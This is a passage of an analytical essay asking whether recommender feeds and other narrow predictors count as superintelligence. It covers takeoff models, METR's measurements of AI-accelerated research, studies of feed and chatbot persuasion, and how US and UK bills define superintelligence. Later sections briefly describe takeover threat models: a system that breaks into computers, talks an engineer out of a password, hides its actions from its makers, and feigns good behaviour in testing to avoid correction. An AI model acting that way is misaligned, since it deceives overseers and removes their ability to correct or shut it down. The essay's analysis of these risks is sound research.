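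As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy computers. Once AI does all of it, better software means more research effort, which produces better software. Suppose the number of computers is fixed, research effort is proportional to the software's efficiency, and the first doubling takes 12 months. A simple model then gives these times:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
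|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, so infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No real system can double infinitely many times. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of some kind to flatten such a curve into an S shape, but nobody knows when. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. Therefore, *r* = 1 is a real threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

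Feedback would also bring some of the rival dates closer together. In the four-task example, if every ratio doubled every three months from today, the machine would beat people at everything in nine months and be four times better at everything in fifteen. The dates for those two definitions would then be six months apart instead of two years.

### The last missing skill

A threshold could also come from complementarity, which means that each skill is worth more when the others are present. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a person a day. A machine that does nine of them a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about 10 times faster, because a person still spends a day on the tenth. If the machine gains just one more skill and does the tenth stage equally fast, the project becomes 1,000 times faster than it was with people alone.

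Scientific American suggests that flexible reasoning may be the missing skill. Models already have far more knowledge and working memory than people, so once they can reason flexibly across many fields, the step to fully superhuman performance may be short.

Complementarity also delays the threshold. Narayanan, commenting on a chart Anthropic published in September 2026, expects people to remain the bottleneck even when AI can do every task someone can specify, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet software reaches users only moderately faster. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

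Patel (2026) agrees that something is missing. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how useful they are at work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI research suits them unusually well. Its results are easy to check, and it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields.

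The missing skill would cause a sudden change only if it arrived suddenly. If the machine in the example first did the tenth stage twice as fast as a person and then four times as fast, the whole project would be about 20 and then 40 times faster. The project's speed would rise with the speed of its slowest stage, so anyone watching that stage would have some warning.

### The case for a slope

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one, and the worse version will already transform the world. In what he calls a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, because doubling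 in four years takes growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated the article, both expected superintelligence to have enormous effects, and they disagreed mainly about the period before it. If Christiano is right, the date when a machine first meets a strict definition of superintelligence will matter less than it seems, because machines that fall just short will already have changed a great deal.

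Genewein and colleagues also doubt that human-level AGI would cause one great change. If progress keeps accelerating, they think "a series of transformative societal changes" is more likely, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another. This view is gradual only in that it involves many steps. Each step could be large, and the next could follow quickly.

Others doubt that progress will accelerate for long. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement would yield less than the one before, and that there was no sign of faster progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, accept that progress has sped up. But they find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting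 harder to find.

Ideas do get harder to find in other fields. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they add that a company with capable AI researchers could run 20 times as many copies within hours or weeks, whereas training that many people takes years. Those copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times cleverer would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

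Smith questions whether the debate about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. He had already observed on his blog, Noahpinion, that people still commute, sit at computers and collect pay cheques much as before, even though he thinks superintelligence is here. This counts against the idea that superintelligence must transform everything at once, but only if the word is used as broadly as he uses it, because superintelligence on the standard definitions does not exist yet.

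### What the measurements show

The most detailed evidence on AI-led research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

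Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index measures well-defined tasks, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the assessment is good evidence against Naam's claim that progress had not sped up.

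It is less clear that AI caused the change. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, that Anthropic's doubling in pace may be a delayed effect of the training method behind reasoning models. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when its first reasoning models came out and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well.

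OpenAI's own data show a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models, which is the penalty for errors in predicting the next token, on OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that the measure leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

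A single increase in pace could come from feedback, or from a new method or a backlog of old ideas. If feedback has begun and is strong enough, progress should keep accelerating, while a new method or a backlog should raise the pace once and then leave it steady. Nostalgebraist reads the data since each company's pace changed as roughly a straight line, which favours a one-time increase, but there are too few data points to be confident.

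Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings make an intelligence explosion moderately more likely. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought. He says that a doubling of pace without a shortage of computing for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views of the second stage, but that a shortage could still come later.

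Some thresholds exist because people set them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nothing special happens to a research programme between 1.97 and 2, but a company may still need a number so that it can decide in advance when to take more precautions.

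### Why recommenders don't bring the threshold closer

Both reasons for expecting a real threshold depend on skills that recommenders lack. A better recommender doesn't design better AI, and neither does a better chess engine or hurricane model.

Recommenders have their own feedback loop. A better feed attracts more viewers, and their responses provide more data, which can improve the feed again. But this loop improves only one kind of prediction, and irreducible error limits how far it can go. Even a much stronger loop can improve a system at only one task, as AlphaGo Zero's did with Go. Scientific American describes how it played against itself millions of times and within days surpassed the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players.

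Advertising money from recommendation feeds helps companies such as Google and Meta pay for AI research. The feeds therefore indirectly speed up that research, but a company could use money from any other source in the same way. Predicting taste is also unlikely to be the last missing skill, since people who describe what models lack mention flexible reasoning, learning on the job and the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

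A few prediction tasks matter for AI research, such as judging which experiment to run next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But Claude is a general-purpose model that can also write the code for the experiment it chooses.

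## Does predicting people well give a machine the power that superintelligence is feared for?

A recommendation system can choose what billions of people see every day, though it can't design a better version of itself. According to the influence claim, that influence gives it the kind of power people fear in a superintelligence, whether or not it is considered intelligent.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a strong case that it does in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he writes that the algorithms that select social media content "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the whole world because they directly influence billions of people. Companies typically design them to maximise clicks. Showing people what they already like gets clicks, but Russell argues that an algorithm can get more by changing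 people's preferences so that they become easier to predict. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes another sentence from the book, in which he says that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its own reward.

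Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He says their algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences and are incredibly good at keeping them scrolling, but do it by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". He doesn't count feeds as superintelligence, which the essay describes as something humanity is close to building. His claim that feeds get people to act against what they want needs different evidence from Russell's claim that the algorithm changes what they want.

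Both accounts depend on how many people a system reaches. If a feed with a hundred million users changes the votes of 1% of them, it changes a million votes. A campaigner who won over ten people every day would need about 270 years to do the same.

### Predicting, selecting and changing

A feed can predict how someone will respond to a post and select the posts most likely to get the responses its owner wants. It may also change what the person believes or wants. TikTok and X openly predict and select, but Russell's version of the influence claim also requires that the feed change people's beliefs or wants.

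Accurate predictions of people's opinions are not evidence that a system changed those opinions. Suppose a feed shows Maria and Tom an article in favour of a new tax. Maria has supported the tax for years. The system gives her a 95% chance of supporting it after she reads the article, but the chance would have been 95% without it. Tom had a 40% chance of supporting the tax, and the article raises it to 50%. The article influenced Tom and not Maria, even though the system can predict Maria's answer far more reliably.

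Tom's records can't show what he would have thought without the article, so the evidence has to come from experiments that give different feeds to randomly chosen groups.

Russell's mechanism also requires that changing people increases the algorithm's reward. If an algorithm is rewarded only for picking the post most likely to get an immediate click, making the user more predictable next month doesn't increase its reward, though it might if the reward covered a whole year's clicks. X's published formula scores one post at a time by the responses it is likely to get, so it doesn't directly reward changing anyone. But platforms also test whole versions of a feed on groups of users to find which versions keep people coming back, and these tests could favour a version that changes its users even if nobody planned it.

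According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, a Berkeley-led team that included Russell found that certain recommendation systems try to manipulate people's preferences, beliefs and moods. The team used simulated users, so its results show that such manipulation is possible, but not that it happens on real platforms. A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls Russell's claim bold and surprising.

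### When clicks and wishes differ

A feed can also harm people without changing their preferences, even if its owner has no bad intent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a feed to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

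In their model, each user has a considered side, which weighs up whether a visit is worthwhile, and an impulsive side, which reacts to the clip on the screen. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of a clip to the considered side.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each clip, that the considered side still wants more.
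- *p* is the chance that a clip makes the impulsive side watch another.

When the considered side has had enough, the user can leave only once the impulsive side lets go. The averages are:

*clips per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The considered side wants ten clips on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. Each further clip lowers the total by 1, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. The table shows what happens as the platform picks clips that are harder to stop watching.

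| Chance that a clip triggers the impulse to watch another | Clips per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the user stops visiting | 0 |

Visits are longest when the user gains nothing from them. A platform that measured only visit length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

Longer visits can also leave the user better off. If the platform found clips that held the considered side's interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.933 with no impulsive watching, visits would again average 15 clips, but the net benefit would be 7.5. The platform can't use visit length to distinguish the two cases. Predicting clicks more accurately wouldn't help, because the platform lacks information about what people value.

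One way to get that information is to ask users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely ratings vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side.

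Altman's description fits only part of these results. Overall, users wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political choices less (by 0.18). When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so giving people what they ask for may also reinforce their existing views.

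*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why political posts do badly. The researchers compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a survey of 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't. According to 404 Media, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on the feed. The algorithm may have been predicting replies quite accurately while its owner mistook argumentative replies for a sign of interest. The study was observational, so it can't show how the posts affected anyone's views.

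### Experiments on real feeds

For several years the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political views. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

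In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

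Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching it on moved opinion in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index combining all these political questions, opinion shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change.

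The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. The accounts they followed would stay in their feeds even if they switched the algorithm off, which may explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. But only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had chosen it. These participants may differ from other users in ways that made them easier to influence.

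Other researchers have built their own rankings to target hostility between parties. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model identified posts expressing attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. People who saw far fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more of them felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but those effects were gone by the final survey.

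*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of five rankings, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, which would reverse roughly two and a half years of rising American polarisation. But they had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and even adding news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of it.

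These experiments are good evidence that selecting posts can change attitudes, but weak evidence that this power comes from predicting people well. Piccardi and colleagues changed attitudes with software that demoted hostile posts. It applied the same crude rule to every user, based on the text of each post, and didn't predict how a particular user would respond.

The measured effects are also much smaller than Harris's claim that social media has wrecked democracies would suggest, though such experiments can miss some of what feeds do. Stray and colleagues could change only desktop feeds, while most people use social media on their phones. Politicians and journalists may also write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them. Those posts would reach the control group too, so comparing the groups wouldn't capture their full effect.

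### Persuasion by language models

A feed can only choose among things people made, while a language model can write its own arguments and answer objections. If knowing a person well were the main source of influence, models should become much more persuasive when given information about the person they are talking to.

In the largest test of political persuasion by AI, personalisation and model size mattered less than training and instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The models persuaded mainly by quickly finding and using relevant information. The methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims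 less accurate.

An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues seems to point the other way. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, among 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading that opponent than a human without the information. This comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the personal information contributed.

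*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) separates persuasion from understanding more directly. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. In one experiment, people and OpenAI's model o3 had to persuade a program that chose rationally according to fixed preferences. People could do this when they had to work out what the program knew and wanted, but o3 could not. When the targets were real people with their own preferences, o3 succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders.

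Machines have now beaten skilled persuaders too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who included elite debaters with large cash incentives and time to prepare, some of whom came back after about eight hours of extra coaching.

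People can change a rating without giving anything up, so ratings are a poor test of what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, AI had sizable effects on these actions too. But its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, so an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be good at getting people to act. All eight strategies designed to change behaviour worked better than the best strategy for changing attitudes.

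### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They argued that most persuasion tests don't measure this. Some only record what people say they believe, and others involve a small cost, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

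The defeat of the debaters counts against the broader view that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It doesn't refute the prediction, because nobody in that experiment acted against their own interest. Signing a petition isn't acting against one's own interest either, and people may be glad to have given to charity. A proper test would compare AI with successful con artists at getting people to do themselves serious harm, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. *AI is not normal technology* was therefore premature in treating the prediction about persuasion as failed or about to fail, but the prediction covers less than it first seemed to.

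Kleinberg and colleagues' model also shows that a system can get people to act against their interests without persuading them of anything. Someone who watches five more clips than they wanted to loses a little time without changing their mind, and across a billion users this adds up to a large loss.

The best persuaders in these experiments were general-purpose language models. Their success is evidence that machines can influence people, but not that a narrow recommendation system can do it as well.

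### What a superintelligence would add

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should worry about power instead of intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A feed has some power in this sense, because it changes what people see and sometimes what they think. The power people fear in a superintelligence is much broader. To take control of an electrical grid, for example, a superintelligence might break into a computer system, earn money to rent more computers, talk an engineer into giving up a password and hide all of this from its makers. It would also have to revise the plan whenever part of it failed.

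A recommendation system can't exercise the power that superintelligence is feared for, because it can't form a plan that involves anything beyond the order of posts. The table separates harms that a feed alone can cause from those that require more.

| Harm | What it takes | Is a feed enough? |
|---|---|---|
| People scroll for longer than they would like | Predicting what will keep them watching | Yes |
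| Many people's political views shift slightly | Selecting what they see | Yes, as on X in 2023 |
| An owner promotes one side in politics | Control of the ranking | Yes, but the aim is the owner's |
| Someone is talked into a ruinous decision | Sustained persuasion suited to the situation | No good evidence that it is |
| A system takes control and resists being shut down | Planning across many domains, and concealment | No |

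People can also change a feed when it does harm. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' study by saying predicted replies had been the largest cause of posts that make people angry. X had recently given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this had cut such posts about tenfold. People fear superintelligence largely because it might prevent its makers from correcting it. In the scenario Narayanan and Kapoor describe, it would pretend to behave well during testing and keep pretending until it was powerful enough to stop.

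People may not correct a feed even when they can. Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of an industry where competition has worked badly. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, the harms are hard to trace to a particular product, and regulators have been slow to act. A company may also fear that a healthier feed will lose users, although the effect on use varies by platform. Stray and colleagues' rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day but increased it on X by about 19 seconds.

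Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. Feeds could contribute to an accumulative risk without becoming more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such harms to be serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

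Reach would matter more in a system that could also plan. Altman writes that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it, and that a small misalignment across so many users could do a great deal of harm. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can write its own arguments, adapt them during a conversation and use other software. If such a system pursued an aim its makers didn't intend, it could use these abilities on an audience as large as a feed's.

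## What are definitions of superintelligence for?

Calling a recommendation feed superintelligent doesn't change the good or harm it does, but the word matters to people who have to act on it, such as a researcher choosing what to study, a forecaster committing to a date, a lawmaker drafting a ban or a company signing a contract. These people need different things from a definition. A narrow definition, which requires only that a system beat people at one prediction task, suits some of these purposes much better than others.

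### A class of systems to study

A concept is useful in research if the things it covers are alike in ways that matter. If a biologist learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, she can infer that it is warm-blooded and feeds its young on milk. A concept can be useful even if its boundary is rough. Someone studying how a machine might seize control of a power grid doesn't need to know whether superintelligence begins at 95% or 99% of cognitive tasks, because the danger would be much the same.

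The narrow sense covers systems that have little in common: a hurricane model, a formula for predicting parole violations, the joke recommender and a small language model from 2019 that predicts the next token better than people do. A researcher who knows only that a system belongs to this group can infer almost nothing else about it, including whether it can act.

This is the right group, though, for studying how people who rely on a system that outperforms them should decide when to overrule it. Experts have usually overruled formulas too often. The problem is similar for a formula and for a machine that surpasses people at everything, but narrow systems are safer to study, and researchers can soon check the outcomes to see who was right. DeepMind's term "Superhuman Narrow AI" already covers the best narrow systems.

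### A question that resolves

A forecasting question needs criteria that a stranger could check. Metaculus therefore replaces the concept of AGI with a list of tests. Its two well-known questions, one about a "weakly general" system and one about a general system, each require a single system to pass all four tests.

| Weakly general system | General system |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
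| Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |

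Forecasters have generally expected the conditions on the first list to be met years before those on the second. Much of the difference comes from the second list's requirement for a dexterous robot, which has little to do with intelligence in the usual sense. A system that had proved every open conjecture in mathematics would still fail if it couldn't build the car. Precise tests also become outdated. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019, so someone has to judge what would have won it.

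Surveys of experts usually use the concept without the tests. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, so anyone who quotes such a date needs to quote the question too.

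If "superintelligence" is used in the narrow sense of beating people at one task, there is no point in forecasting when it will first arrive, because it already has. Machines have beaten people at arithmetic since the seventeenth century and at some predictions about people since at least the 1950s. Individual prediction tasks still make excellent forecasting questions, but the question has to specify the task and the human opponent, because the word "superintelligence" specifies neither. For example, forecasters could usefully disagree about when a recommender will predict a viewer's film ratings better than the viewer's spouse can, and a contest could settle it.

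### The American government's new word

Under the US executive branch's terminology, a video recommender has counted as superintelligent since 29 September 2026. On that day President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

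A feed clearly meets the order's definition because it makes both predictions and recommendations, and a spam filter meets it too. The definition is broader than the label claim, since it would count even a recommender that performed worse than chance as Super Intelligence, while the label claim at least requires a system to beat people at something.

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that "super" was much more accurate, and that the world would soon find out whether he had the power to make the change. He also polled his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform. *Trump orders US agencies to call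 AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and notes that the order cites no other consultation.

He has had some success. Hendrix reports that Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the term on an earnings call. Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments. A State Department page calls a programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

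The legal effect is small so far. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, explains that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. But the order could lead to a change in the law, because it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the current definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella's article of 6 December still gives the borrowed definition.

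The order's definition mainly causes confusion. "Superintelligence" was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, and officials now need another way to refer to what it used to mean. Wiley warns that federal language could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. It would be worse if Congress wrote the order's definition into general law and later banned superintelligence without redefining it, because the ban, read literally, would cover spam filters.

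### A boundary that a court can apply

A judge must be able to decide whether a law covers a particular system, and the company must be able to work this out before building it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. Three bills from 2025 and 2026 approach this problem in quite different ways.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses its definition of superintelligence mainly to specify which risks the Department of Energy should study. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that enables long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. The penalties depend on the amount of computation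 used in training, not on this definition. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must submit it for testing before deploying it, or pay at least $1 million a day.

A court can apply that number without any theory of intelligence, and a recommender falls far below it. Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter for each item of data, so a recommender with a billion parameters and five trillion recorded user actions would need about 3 × 10²² operations, around 1/3,000 of the threshold. Today's frontier models are almost certainly above it. The threshold's weakness is that it measures the computation used in training rather than the system's ability, so a company that learned to train a dangerous system with less computation could stay below it. The bill allows another definition if the Secretary of Energy proposes one and Congress approves it.

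The definition of superintelligence matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, the day after Trump's speech at the United Nations. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two tests, and a system that meets either would be banned permanently. The first covers systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have them. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

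A feed plainly fails the second test. It probably fails the first too, although a prosecutor might argue that the words "or tasks" cover X's system because it predicts 15 different responses to a post. A court would more likely see one kind of prediction made 15 times. The phrase about easy modification is a greater risk for recommenders like the one engineers built for YouTube by adapting a language model. If such a system kept most of the original model's general ability, a little further training might bring it back.

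The bill is much more likely to cover a current frontier model. Such a model can write, translate, program, do mathematics and answer medical questions at or above the level of most people, and many readers would call that a broad range. The first test doesn't require a model to match people in most domains, and it doesn't state which people the model must match. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill, describes the test as exceeding human cognitive ability, but under the sponsors' wording, matching it is enough. The bill could therefore outlaw products that a billion people already use, even though it is meant to prevent a future technology.

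The sponsors evidently don't intend this. The same bill pauses advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then requires approval before a company can deploy a system. Those provisions would be largely pointless if the most advanced current systems were already illegal, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. But a developer facing 20 years in prison would want a stronger assurance than an argument from context. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Depending on how the full text defines these characteristics, the ban could cover even more systems.

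Changing "a broad range" to "virtually all" would exempt current models from the ban. It would also delay the ban until a system was better than people at nearly everything, by which time a ban might be impossible to enforce. The second test partly deals with this problem, since it doesn't depend on breadth.

The British bill relies on that idea alone. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't require the system to be good at many things, or better than people at any of them. A program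 that could shut down military communications and do nothing else would count if it could adapt in ways its developers hadn't fully specified.

This is the only one of the three bills under which a narrow system could be a superintelligence, but a narrow predictor still wouldn't be one. A feed is an AI system under the draft because it adapts to its users, but it can't stop an army or a police force from doing its job. It would also be hard to prove that a feed subverts the government by changing how people vote, because the shifts researchers have measured are small.

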